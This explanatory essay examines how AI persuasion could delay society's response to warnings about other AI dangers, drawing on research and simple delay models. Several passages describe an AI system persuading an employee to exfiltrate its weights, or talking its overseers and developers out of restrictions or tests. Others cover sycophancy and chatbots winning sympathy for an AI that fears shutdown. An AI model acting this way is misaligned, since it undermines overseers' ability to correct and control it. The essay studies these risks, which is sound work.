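# AI persuasion as a threat to society's response to warnings about other dangers

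## What is a warning interval, and how could persuasion affect it?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change people's beliefs, attitudes or actions by communicating with them. Most research on it studies chatbots that can converse in writing on almost any subject, and most of the worry concerns direct harm, such as scams and propaganda. A less familiar argument is that AI persuasion might also slow society's response to AI dangers that have little to do with persuasion, such as AI-aided cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Societies cope with these dangers by spotting signs of trouble early and acting on them, and both depend on what people believe, which AI systems may be able to change.

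### Warnings and the time they leave

People who assess AI risk usually divide it into separate kinds of danger. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments commissioned at a 2023 summit, covers manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over AI systems under separate headings, each with its own evidence. A *domain* is a kind of danger that experts assess separately in this way.

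A *warning* is an event, a test result or an expert statement showing that a danger is closer or more real than people had assumed. One such event occurred when AI agents taking an OpenAI cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio and colleagues describe a test result of this kind, from a study in which an OpenAI model beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols.

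The *warning interval* is the time between the first detectable warning in a domain and the point after which nobody can contain the danger. Writers on AI risk often call the end of this interval the point of no return. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a LessWrong forum post, points out that a useful warning has to come before the point of no return, and that humanity could pass that point without noticing. The researchers interviewed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) propose a way to track signs of lost control and tell policymakers while there is still time. The interval starts when somebody *could* have detected the danger, which may be well before anybody does, and its end may become clear only in hindsight, if at all.

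OpenAI's Astra model was the subject of a recent warning about cybersecurity. "Critical" is the top level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws the defenders do not yet know about) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a high-level goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra was the company's first model to reach it.

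Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Because its training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra also did well on that test, and during it discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

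This is useful as a warning because none of it was an attack on anyone. The test gives little indication of how long the interval is, which would depend on factors outside the test, such as how soon attackers get a comparable model without safeguards and how fast defenders can fix their software. The start of the interval is also debatable, because OpenAI had been treating its models as "High" capability in cybersecurity, one level down, since February.

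Warnings can arrive in more than one domain at once. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the safety document published with the model also reported a substantial decline in how well people can monitor its written reasoning. This second finding bears on whether people can keep track of an AI system, whatever it is doing.

### From warning to action

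To act on a warning, people have to *notice* it, *interpret* it, *decide* what to do and *carry out* the decision. The time this takes is the *response lag*. These four stages loosely follow how disaster researchers describe emergencies. In Mileti and Peek's (2000) account of warnings about nuclear power plant accidents, staff first recognise that something is abnormal and then judge whether it threatens the public. Someone then chooses whom to notify, and emergency managers decide whether to warn the public and which protective action to recommend. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a review of research on public alerts, found that some time almost always passes between receiving an alert and taking protective action. People spend part of that time on what researchers call milling, which means looking around and asking one another whether the danger is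 real.

With Astra, the early stages went quickly. The first test results came in over a few days, OpenAI reached its "cannot rule out" judgement on the evening of 6 August, and it told the public the next day. Its *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not the company planned to release it, so OpenAI did not have to devise a response from scratch. Putting the safeguards in place took longer. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that fell short of its new security requirements, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and delayed parts of the model's development and release. (It also paused some of its largest training runs for two weeks, but that was because of the Hugging Face break-in.) By 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, the company considered its safeguards good enough for a release,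 with tighter limits on the most advanced cyber functions.

That is close to the easiest possible case, because one company owned the model, ran the tests and had written the rule beforehand. A parliament or a group of rival companies would usually know less and have no agreed rule to apply.

The interpreting stage leaves the most room for argument. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, describes a scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to make a devastating bioweapon. Such a disaster might turn governments against AI development, but AI companies could also present it as a reason to let them hurry, since the world would now need better AI to defend against pandemics. They might well be sincere, and they might even be right. OpenAI itself argues that models like Astra should help defenders find flaws before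 attackers do. The same facts can support opposite policies, and one side has to win the argument before either policy is adopted.

*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions more broadly whether societies can still hear warnings as they once did, now that their sources of information have deteriorated. If persuasion adds delay at any of the four stages, society has less time to act, even though the danger arrives no sooner. The *effective warning interval* is the warning interval minus those delays.

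### Persuasion, manipulation, deference and lobbying

Discussions of AI influence often use "persuasion" to mean several things, which are worth distinguishing because they call for different evidence. Suppose a government official must decide whether to restrict a model after a test result like Astra's, and uses an AI assistant to prepare the decision.

*Persuasion* means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions by communicating with them, honestly or not. If the assistant presents the test results and argues that a restriction would hurt defenders more than attackers, and the official comes to agree, the assistant has persuaded the official. This isn't necessarily wrong. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses the term "rational persuasion" for influence that has open aims and relies on facts and reasons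 the other person is free to examine.

Persuasion becomes *manipulation* when it works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. The assistant might leave out the one test that went badly, or invent a deadline to rush the official. Akbulut and colleagues class manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion, and deception as the special case in which someone deliberately causes a false belief. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how to tell manipulation from legitimate influence. The distinction matters less for the warning interval, because an honest but mistaken argument can delay a decision for as long as a dishonest one.

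An AI system can influence people without arguing if they show *deference*, which means accepting what a source says because it is usually right, without weighing its reasons. Here the official approves the assistant's recommendation because the last two hundred were sound. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, gives the example of a doctor who adopts an AI system's diagnosis without knowing which features of the case it weighed most heavily. A serious argument for doing so is that if the system is right more often than the doctor, adding the doctor's own judgement may only make the result worse. Lange still thinks the diagnosis should count as one reason among others, partly because a good record can make a system seem infallible. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post about AI systems with goals their makers did not intend, argues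 that the picture of a pushy salesman is wrong because people will have strong incentives to believe such a system, and that the main question is whether they notice when something is wrong.

Finally, *lobbying* is an activity of organisations. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying and Influence* (2024) defines lobbying and influence activities as actions that promote an actor's interests in public decisions, whether they target officials, the media or a wider audience. In the example, the company that sells the model might brief the official's minister and pay for advertisements against the restriction. The OECD regards lobbying as a legitimate way to take part in public decisions, but objects when it is covert or misleading, as when lobbyists hide who is behind a message. A lobbying campaign may use honest persuasion, manipulation or both. AI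 can help with either, and OECD analysts expect it to make legitimate influence more efficient and to enable illegitimate methods such as deepfakes.

### How experiments measure a change of mind

Most of the numbers in this field come from experiments with the same basic design. For example, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. Two groups talked with either an AI system or a human that tried to persuade them, while a control group discussed a neutral, non-political topic with an AI system. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterward, everyone rated the policy again.

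Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the conversation, so a difference afterwards is likely to come from the conversation. The control group shows how much answers would have changed anyway, for instance because people answer a little differently the second time. If the control group ended at an average of 50 and the persuaded group at 58, the effect would be 8 percentage points. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measures persuasion in the same way.

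The choice of control can change the result considerably. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards that favoured one side, as the chatbot did, so the measured effect is what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. A smaller effect in that study would not show that its AI system was less persuasive than the one in Hackenburg's experiments.

Other studies report effects in *standard deviations*, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average and let researchers compare results from different scales. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gives one result in several units. One openly persuasive conversation about a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. If opinions followed a bell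 curve, that would move a person from the exact middle to ahead of about 64% of the others. The shift was 0.49 points on the study's five-point scale, or about 12 points if that scale is stretched to run from 0 to 100. Velez and colleagues also treated one question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as an imaginary ballot, and by that measure the conversation moved 21% of the vote.

So one conversation yields 0.36, 0.49, 12 or 21, depending on the unit. The last two cause the most confusion because both go by the name of percentage points. The 12 is a shift in average agreement. The 21 is a change in the share of people on one side of a line, and it can be large when many people start close to that line. (Velez and colleagues counted neutral answers as votes against.)

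Ratings also measure opinions rather than behaviour. Some experiments do measure behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, gave participants a £1 bonus and recorded how much of it they donated to charity after a conversation. But the participants are mostly members of the public in online studies, and the researchers record only opinions and small sums of money. The argument about warning intervals needs something like an estimate of how many weeks a regulator loses, and there is no way to calculate that from 12 points on a survey.

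### The claim under examination

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems can already out-persuade expert humans in written conversation. The claim is that this ability could shorten the effective warning interval for dangers otherwise unrelated to persuasion, leaving people less time to act on them. It could weaken oversight (the work of those who check, correct, restrict or stop AI systems), distort how people interpret a warning, or help block the response that the warning calls for.

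## Who has argued that persuasion matters most through its effect on other dangers?

The claim came from two kinds of work. Researchers who study how societies cope with crises explained why action depends on shared beliefs, mostly without considering AI persuasion. Writers on AI risk then added an argument about time. Most of these writers say only that persuasion's indirect effect is large, not that it outweighs the direct harm.

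### Why a crisis response needs shared beliefs

*Epistemic security* is a society's ability to form accurate shared beliefs and act on them, especially in a crisis. In *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) looked at how it can fail. They held workshops in which professionals worked through six invented crises, including a pandemic, an economic collapse and a state campaign of fake news. In another, called "epistemic babble", the public has lost the ability to tell truth from fiction. For each crisis they mapped who would obstruct the response, who would try to help, and where the flow of information was vulnerable.

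The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre that helped to run the workshops, explains the conclusion in *Tackling misinformation during crisis*. People are less likely to act together if they disagree about what the crisis is or whether the proposed response would work. So a government could fully accept a warning and still do nothing because ministers had come to doubt the remedy. CSER's example is Covid-19, when false claims about cures, the origin of the virus and face coverings made a joint response harder to organise. That happened without persuasive chatbots, and the workshops can only suggest how a delay might happen, not how long it would last.

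Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, later argued that the subject is urgent because societies need more and more epistemic security to cope with the risks they face. (GCR stands for "global catastrophic risk".) Seger does not claim that societies are especially bad at handling information, or that they are about to get much worse. Basing the case on rising need makes it easier to defend, because a delay that did little harm in a slow crisis could do a great deal in a fast one. Seger (2026), in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, a report for the think tank Demos, adds that bad information can fuel a crisis as well as slow the response to it, which would leave even less time to act.

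### How persuasion uses up time

In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts the course of AI, argued that the deadline for preventing an AI takeover is the point of no return, which may come well before the takeover itself. Better propaganda tools would in effect bring that deadline forward, he argued, because they would damage collective reasoning and make society worse at noticing and solving problems of every kind, including AI safety. An earlier deadline shortens the effective warning interval.

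Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools to improve gradually, defences to improve too, and collective reasoning to get somewhat worse overall, but did not expect society to go mad. Kokotajlo gave about a 5% chance that the problem would prove more important than AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, asked whether persuasive AI would arrive early enough to make a difference. Barnes reasoned that once AI systems can plan strategically over months, people should worry mainly about systems that seek power, for which manipulation is just one tool. Persuasion therefore deserves separate attention mainly if persuasive AI comes first, and there is some reason to think it might. A company can train a chatbot to persuade by paying people to talk to it for ten minutes and then asking what they think. Training a system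 to act sensibly over months or years is much harder.

Barnes put rough probabilities on three kinds of system becoming possible at least a year before that sort of planning:

- 15% for an AI that about half of people would trust above other sources, even after hearing that it might be lying to them
- 30% for a companion that, after some months, would influence about half of its users as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner does
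- 30% for an assistant that about half of its users would trust more than their friends on questions they cannot check.

Barnes called these "very made-up numbers", and part of the reasoning behind them is now out of date. In 2021 there seemed to be no scalable way to change political opinions in a short conversation. Experiments have since found that chatbots can do this, at least judging by the opinions people report immediately afterwards.

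Kokotajlo, replying to Barnes, thought even the companion and the assistant were more extreme than anything the next few years would bring. He thought the world would be dangerous enough if AI made censorship a hundred times cheaper and doubled the effect of ordinary propaganda.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider what would happen if AI sped up research enough to fit a century of technological progress into ten years. People would still think at the old speed, and many institutions would keep their old timetables. As an illustration, they imagine the last hundred years happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. By the same arithmetic, a two-week delay would use up 4% of a one-year warning interval, but 38% if the danger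 developed ten times faster.

MacAskill and Moorhouse list "epistemic disruption", meaning AI's effect on how people reason, as one of the "grand challenges", alongside AI takeover and new weapons. They point out that better reasoning would help with most of the other challenges. They also worry that people who know AI can argue well for anything will stop listening to arguments, including sound ones. Society could then ignore a true and important warning even if no one had persuaded people that it was false.

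Gausen (2025) made a version of this argument from inside government, in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk to AI safety researchers about experiments at the UK's AI Security Institute. Gausen called influence "foundational" to many other threats because an AI system may need a human to do something for it. For example, a system that cannot copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of a company's computers might persuade an employee to do it.

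Gausen treats persuasion as a step within the other danger, which could make that danger more likely or bring it on sooner, whereas Kokotajlo argues that persuasion delays the people who should be responding. Gausen's experiments, with nearly 100,000 participants in all, don't test either claim directly. The closest they come is a set of games in which AI systems were better than humans at getting secrets out of people, who had an incentive not to share them with an AI.

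Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, make the broadest case. They describe three ways AI could damage collective reasoning: persuasion and manipulation, people handing over their thinking to machines, and feedback loops that narrow the range of ideas in circulation. They think each is likely to make the others worse. They conclude that humanity's ability to handle risks from AI and other sources may depend on how well its institutions hold up, and that it may be critical to act before that ability is gone. Seger and Gausen are among the 30 authors, so the paper partly repeats their earlier case and shouldn't count as independent support.

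### The argument in five premises

Put together, these works suggest the following argument:

1. AI systems can shift beliefs that bear on the response to some other danger.
2. The people whose beliefs shift matter to that response.
3. The shift favours delay.
4. The shift comes before the other danger is past containing.
5. Nothing offsets the delay, such as better defences or AI that helps people to understand warnings.

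If all five claims are true, persuasion shortens the time society has to respond effectively to a warning. No author discussed here defends all five, and some are better supported than others.

Premise 1, that AI can shift beliefs, has the best evidence, because Gausen's institute and others have tested it on large numbers of people. Seger and colleagues had no such experiments in 2020 and were writing about information technology in general. The remaining doubt is about which beliefs AI can shift, since a voter's opinion on a tax may be easier to change than a specialist's reading of a laboratory result. The argument doesn't always need this premise, though, because the blanket distrust that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would also slow a response.

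Seger and colleagues give the fullest defence of premise 2, that these people matter. They argue that many people take part in a democratic decision, so interference can delay it at many points. Kokotajlo adds that a decline in reasoning among the few people working on AI risk would be almost as bad as a general decline. Gausen assumes that an AI system can reach somebody whose help it needs. None of these arguments establishes that opinion shifts of the size seen in experiments would change what a regulator does.

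The authors most often assume without argument that the shift favours delay (premise 3). Barnes does describe how it could happen. In one imagined, pessimistic scenario, companies facing unwelcome regulation use their companion chatbots to win sympathy for an AI that "is afraid of getting modified or shut down". The other authors mostly rely on confusion and disagreement, which don't push people in any particular direction.

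Whether confusion causes delay depends on what happens when people disagree. If a parliament must pass a law before anyone restricts a model, the model stays in use until enough members agree. But safeguards may stay in place despite disagreement if a rule already requires them once a model fails a test, as OpenAI's rules did for Astra. Persuasion could also push a government into acting too fast, which would do a different kind of harm.

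Kokotajlo and Barnes both argue only that persuasion could come early enough (premise 4), since it doesn't require an AI that can do everything a human can. Kokotajlo called this plausible, and Barnes gave none of the three systems more than a 30% chance. AI systems now out-persuade expert humans in written conversation, so the ability has arrived in time for any danger still ahead. It is less certain that people will use it widely on the relevant questions during the period that matters.

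The authors disagree most about whether anything offsets the delay (premise 5). MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to improve reasoning overall, partly because they assume that customers will prefer honest and reliable models and that competition will therefore favour them. Barnes expected companies to train on customer feedback and so produce systems that tell people what they want to hear. The two predictions rest on different guesses about what customers reward when they can't check an answer. People soon find out whether an assistant has fixed their program, but they may not find out whether it was right about the danger of a new virus until it is too late.

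Yang and colleagues take a middle position. They think AI could be an exceptionally powerful means of improving collective reasoning, but that this won't happen by default. Barnes thinks a lot depends on whether people adopt truthful assistants before persuasive systems spread. If they do, those assistants can filter out manipulation later. If persuasive systems spread first, whoever controls them may be able to capture any attempt to certify which AI is truthful.

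### Three kinds of persuader

The premises also change with who, or what, is doing the persuading.

The most familiar case is *people using AI*, such as a company that wants to avoid regulation or a government that wants a rival to hesitate. They already have the tools and plenty of money. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world spends perhaps ten billion dollars a year on propaganda and hundreds of billions on digital advertising. They would cause delay on purpose, but only where delay serves them. The weak point is the assumption that nothing offsets the effect, since their opponents can use the same tools. Kokotajlo answered that the tools would be unevenly distributed, with larger movements having more money and data to improve them.

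*An AI with aims of its own* would have more choice about whom to persuade. It could concentrate on the people who oversee it and, if it won them over, would have less need to move public opinion. It might also have a standing reason to favour delay, because restrictions would interfere with most aims. But that reason is strongest for warnings about the AI itself. It would have no obvious reason to stop officials from responding to an engineered virus, unless the response included shutting down large AI models. Barnes pointed out that a system able to run such a campaign might already be the greater danger.

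An AI can influence people as a side effect of pleasing them, without a plan or ill will on anyone's part. Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree *sycophancy*, and Yang and colleagues class it as an unintentional harm, separate from misuse. Barnes predicted that assistants would learn to give compelling arguments for what the user already thinks and weak versions of the other side's arguments. This fits the first premise poorly, because the assistant may not change anyone's view. Suppose it tells an official who is worried by a test result that the worry is reasonable, and tells a colleague who thinks the worry is overblown that this is reasonable too. Both become harder to persuade. If the response needs both of them, it comes later, even though the assistant never argued for delay.

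Seger and colleagues had already allowed for unintended harm in 2020 by writing about "adversaries and blunderers", and the second term fits a sycophantic assistant quite well. They also recommend ways of detecting hostile interference quickly in a crisis, but those methods would miss an assistant whose users are all satisfied with it.

### Is persuasion a separate threat?

On a rival view, persuasion is only a symptom of other problems. An AI that manipulates its overseers has the wrong aims, which is a failure of alignment. If a company uses AI to deceive voters, that is misuse of a tool. Even sycophancy can count as an alignment failure, because developers wanted a helpful assistant and trained a flattering one. If so, people should work on the underlying problems, and a separate category for persuasion would only divide their attention.

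Barnes makes much of the case for this view. Asking people whether an explanation convinced them is easier than having experts check whether it was correct, so training tends to reward convincing explanations over true ones. Barnes calls this a special case of the alignment problem, which implies that progress on alignment should also reduce harmful persuasion. Barnes also warns that people who worry about declining public reasoning have usually been wrong, and that social media, for example, probably doesn't increase polarisation.

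In the end Barnes was unsure whether to regard persuasion as its own threat, as an example of alignment difficulty, or as one factor in how the world might change. Barnes estimated that the persuasion problem as distinct from alignment is perhaps ten times smaller than the standard alignment problem, but also suggested that about a quarter of the catastrophes that look like alignment failures would involve persuasion across society. These figures are compatible because the first covers only what would be left after solving alignment, while the second includes catastrophes in which persuasion is only one part. The second is the relevant one for warning intervals, because a delay takes up the same amount of time whatever its cause.

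The rival view also leaves out some cases. An AI system that faithfully does what a lobbyist asks is aligned with the lobbyist, so better alignment in that sense wouldn't prevent a misleading campaign, though rules against misuse might. Neither alignment nor those rules would prevent an honest assistant from giving thousands of officials the same mistaken argument, since nobody has misused it and its aims may be good.

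MacAskill and Moorhouse object to a broader form of the rival view, which they call "all or nothing". It holds that everything depends on alignment, because aligned superintelligent AI would solve humanity's other problems and misaligned AI would leave humanity powerless. They reply that some challenges will come before any aligned superintelligence does. Delays in responding to today's cyber or biological warnings would be among those challenges.

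*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, treats the erosion of shared knowledge as a systemic risk, meaning one that builds up from many AI systems, none of which does much damage alone. One mechanism it describes is "epistemic learned helplessness", in which people find it so hard to tell truth from falsehood that they stop trying. If the risk is systemic, looking for a misaligned model or a malicious user will miss most of the problem. The claim is also hard to test, because a gradual decline with no identifiable source could have many causes besides AI.

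For warning intervals, whether anybody counts persuasion's effect on the other dangers probably matters more than which category persuasion belongs to. People who assess cyberattacks may leave persuasion to somebody else, who may look only at the harm it does directly. A company that scores each domain separately, as some safety frameworks do, could then record accurately how well a model hacks and how well it persuades, but have nowhere to record that its persuasion could slow the response to its hacking.

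## Would persuasion really shorten the interval in every other domain?

Persuasion would hardly slow society's response to some dangers, and a delay that ruins the response to one danger can be harmless with another. Two small models illustrate these differences with invented numbers, because nobody knows how long the warning interval is for any AI danger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, also lists how a warning turns into useful change among its open questions.

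### Subtracting the delay

In the simplest model, *slack*, or the time to spare, is the warning interval minus the response lag. If slack is negative, the response comes too late.

Suppose three dangers have warning intervals of 9, 12 and 24 months, and society needs 8 months to respond to any of them. That leaves 1, 4 and 16 months to spare. If persuasion adds 3 months to each response, society misses the first deadline by 2 months, but still meets the second with 1 month to spare and the third with 13.

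Whether persuasion matters most for the fastest dangers depends on the response lag. The table shows the same subtraction for a much faster and a much slower response. Each cell gives the slack, in months, before and after the 3-month delay.

| Response lag | 9-month interval | 12-month interval | 24-month interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8 → 5 | 11 → 8 | 23 → 20 |
| 8 months | 1 → −2 | 4 → 1 | 16 → 13 |
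| 22 months | −13 → −16 | −10 → −13 | 2 → −1 |

With a lag of 1 month, the delay does no damage anywhere. If the lag is 22 months, society fails on the two faster dangers even without the delay, so the delay changes the outcome only for the slowest. In general, a 3-month delay turns success into failure only where there was less than 3 months of slack.

Both added lags have some basis in fact. OpenAI needed 25 days, just under a month, to put safeguards around Astra. The longer lag comes from *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which examined 684 US federal documents about AI. Several of the measures that became law took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment, and the slowest took 664 days, or about 22 months. For comparison, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5.

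The 664-day measure concerned a research fellowship programme at the National Weather Service, so no emergency sped it up. On the other hand, the count starts only when somebody proposes a measure, and leaves out the time it takes to notice a danger and agree that it needs a law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. If a response needs such a law, it may have little chance of arriving in time even without AI persuasion.

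### Treating the response as a matter of chance

Few responses have a date that can be known in advance, so a second model estimates how likely a sufficient response is to begin before the interval ends.

A response is sufficient here if it would contain the danger. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), a paper about AI-driven robots and their effects on work, proposes a useful test for when governance lag ends. A change in an enforceable obligation ends it, and so does the opening of a formal regulatory review, but public statements and preliminary consultations do not. Warning intervals need a higher standard because a review doesn't contain a danger by itself.

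Let *h* be the monthly rate at which such a response begins, provided that none has begun yet. If *h* is 0.1, there is roughly a 10% chance each month. To find the chance over a whole interval of *W* months, divide it into many short steps, each *d* months long. The chance that nothing begins during one step is 1 − *hd*. Multiplying this by itself for all the steps gives the chance that nothing begins at all, and as the steps get shorter the product approaches exp(−*hW*), where exp means the number 2.718... raised to the power in brackets. The chance of acting in time is what remains:

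P = 1 − exp(−*hW*)

Now suppose that persuasion cuts the rate by a share *r*, so that *h* becomes (1 − *r*)*h*. Then:

P = 1 − exp(−(1 − *r*)*h* × *W*) = 1 − exp(−*h* × (1 − *r*)*W*)

The last step only moves the factor (1 − *r*) from the rate to the interval. It means that slowing the response by 30% reduces the chance of success exactly as much as losing 30% of the interval would. In this model, (1 − *r*)*W* is the effective warning interval. (If a response takes months to carry out, *W* has to end that much earlier, at the last moment when starting would still help.)

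With *h* at 0.1 and *r* at 0.3, the results are:

| Warning interval | Chance of acting in time | Chance with persuasion | Effective interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 45% | 34% | 4.2 months |
| 12 months | 70% | 57% | 8.4 months |
| 24 months | 91% | 81% | 16.8 months |

The loss is largest for intervals of about 12 months, because a very short interval left society little chance of success to lose, and a very long one still leaves time for a slow response to begin. The chance of failure, however, rises most in proportion for dangers with long intervals, where people would have had most reason to feel safe. It doubles from 9% to 19% for the 24-month danger, but rises by only a fifth, from 55% to 66%, for the 6-month danger.

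In this calculation, persuasion shortens the effective interval in every domain only because *r* is the same throughout. The argument needs evidence for that assumption.

If it does hold, the combined effect is worse than any single row of the table suggests. If society has to respond in time to all three dangers, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of success falls from 29% to 16%. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of how AI failures might spread, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn that assessing each danger in isolation can miss shared causes like this, though they don't estimate how much time such a cause might take away.

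### A shorter interval or a slower response

So far persuasion has used up the warning interval by slowing the people who should be acting. It could also shorten the interval itself. The danger might grow faster, as in Gausen's example of an AI system that persuades an employee to copy out its weights. Or the first detectable warning might come later if an AI system convinced its developer to drop the test that would have revealed the danger.

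In the subtraction model, shortening the interval by 3 months has the same effect as lengthening the response by 3 months. In the rate model, the effects of a shorter interval and a slower response multiply. If a 12-month interval shrinks to 9 months and persuasion also cuts the response rate by 30%, the effective interval is 6.3 months, and the chance of acting in time falls from 70% to 47%.

The distinction matters mainly because the two problems need different remedies. Rules and plans prepared in advance can make up for a slow response, but they can't recover the months before anybody could see the danger. Better tests and tighter security are more relevant to that delay. Evidence of a shrinking interval has to come from testers and insiders, and evidence of a slower response from officials, managers and voters.

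### When a delay costs more than its own length

There seems to be no published model of AI persuasion and warning intervals. The closest models come from ecology, where researchers ask how early people must notice that a lake or fishery is about to deteriorate in order to prevent it.

Contamin and Ellison (2009), in *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, simulated a lake into which people release more and more phosphorus. Beyond a certain point, phosphorus stored in the sediment starts to return to the water, and the lake turns murky with algae. One of the model's parameters is the number of years before a manager intervenes, which may include the time needed "to convince industry to stop". That is close to the delay at issue here, although the model does not include AI persuasion.

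In the slowest response they tested, the manager takes 10 years to begin and another 50 to finish, and never cuts the pollution by more than half. This response still saved the lake with 30 years' warning when the extra phosphorus came from a factory pipe, but it needed 70 years when the phosphorus came from farmland, because the soil keeps releasing it long after farmers stop adding more. Even the fastest response to farmland pollution, which begins at once and ends all the pollution within two years, needed at least 35 years' warning.

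The best warning signs could also reliably reveal the coming change up to 40 years ahead for the pipe, compared with about 5 years for farmland. Even a very slow manager would have around 10 years to spare with the pipe, while a very fast one would be 30 years too late with the farms. Because action on the farms would already come too late, lobbying could not make the outcome there much worse.

Contamin and Ellison also found that the warning people need grows exponentially as the intervention takes longer. The subtraction model assumes that a month of delay shortens the interval by exactly a month, which is too optimistic for any self-reinforcing danger. While one company holds a dangerous model, it can switch the model off, but once there are copies on thousands of computers, switching off its own copy achieves very little. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes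 this point with lockdowns and border closures, which work far better before a disease has spread than afterwards.

The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010) describes a model of a fishery in which managers who can cut fishing at once may be able to wait until a collapse has begun and still reverse it. If they can only restore habitat gradually, the warning signs usually appear too late. By analogy, persuasion should do less harm where the remedy is quick, such as a company withdrawing a model from its own servers, than where it is slow, such as thousands of organisations repairing their software.

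The rate model has a similar weakness, because it assumes that people are as ready to act in the eleventh month as in the first, and public attention often fades. Suppose people would act only during the first 6 months after a warning, but at twice the rate, 0.2 a month. Without persuasion, the chance of acting within a 12-month interval is still 70%. If persuasion keeps everyone from acting for the first 3 months, the chance drops to 45%, compared with 59% when readiness stays constant. If readiness instead rises steeply as the danger becomes obvious, the same 3-month delay may barely lower the chance.

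### When persuasion makes little difference

Some responses begin without anyone having to be persuaded first. Liu wants governments to set thresholds in advance, so that help for workers starts automatically once robots have replaced enough of their labour. Under such a rule, *r* should be close to zero at the moment of decision. Persuasion can still slow the people who write the rule or carry it out, and Liu warns that companies may manipulate the numbers that trigger it.

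In other domains, a few specialists decide how to respond. When somebody finds a serious flaw in a web browser, the browser's engineers can write and release a fix within days, whatever the public thinks. A campaign that persuaded a million members of the public would not slow this response, but one aimed at the engineers might. The value of *r* therefore depends on whom the persuader can reach as well as on how persuasive it is.

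Some dangers can also be postponed. Sienicki and Sienicki compare the time between important changes to AI systems with the time institutions need to assess and respond to them. They point out that a slower institution isn't necessarily a problem, because existing restrictions may already cover the change, or the developer may hold back the new system until the response is ready. In the second case, the interval gets longer along with the delay. Holding back only works while the developer controls the danger, and it wouldn't stop attackers who already have what they need.

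Even where belief matters, its importance varies. Siam, Lindell and Wang (2024), in *Modeling of multi-hazard warning dissemination time distributions*, simulated how warnings spread among residents during two 2018 disasters, a tsunami in Palu, Indonesia, and a wildfire in Mati, Greece. They treated the time a household needs to reach safety as the result of four delays, much like the response lag here: the authorities take time to issue a warning, the warning takes time to arrive, and the household has to prepare and then travel. They also varied "warning belief", the share of residents firmly convinced that the threat is real.

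Raising that share from 20% to 40% cut the simulated death rate from 27.7% to 21.0% in the tsunami and from 17.4% to 13.8% in the fire. Increases beyond about 60% in the tsunami and 40% in the fire did not reduce deaths further. A persuader who lowered the share from 90% to 70% would therefore cause no extra deaths in either disaster. Lowering it from 60% to 40% would cause extra deaths in the tsunami but not in the fire, where residents have more time.

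Households can flee one by one, but restricting an AI model may require a majority in parliament. A small shift in opinion could then matter a great deal if support is near 50%, while a large shift could have no effect if support is far from that threshold. This makes it hard to defend using a single *r* for every domain.

### How large the effect might be, and in which direction

Persuasion could also speed up a response, which the rate model represents as a negative *r*. If advocates of action raised the monthly rate by 30%, a 12-month interval would be equivalent to 15.6 months at the original rate, and the chance of acting in time would rise from 70% to 79%. This 9-point gain is smaller than the 13-point loss when persuasion slows the response by 30%. So if AI persuasion were equally likely to raise or lower the rate by 30%, the average chance of acting in time would fall slightly below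 70%.

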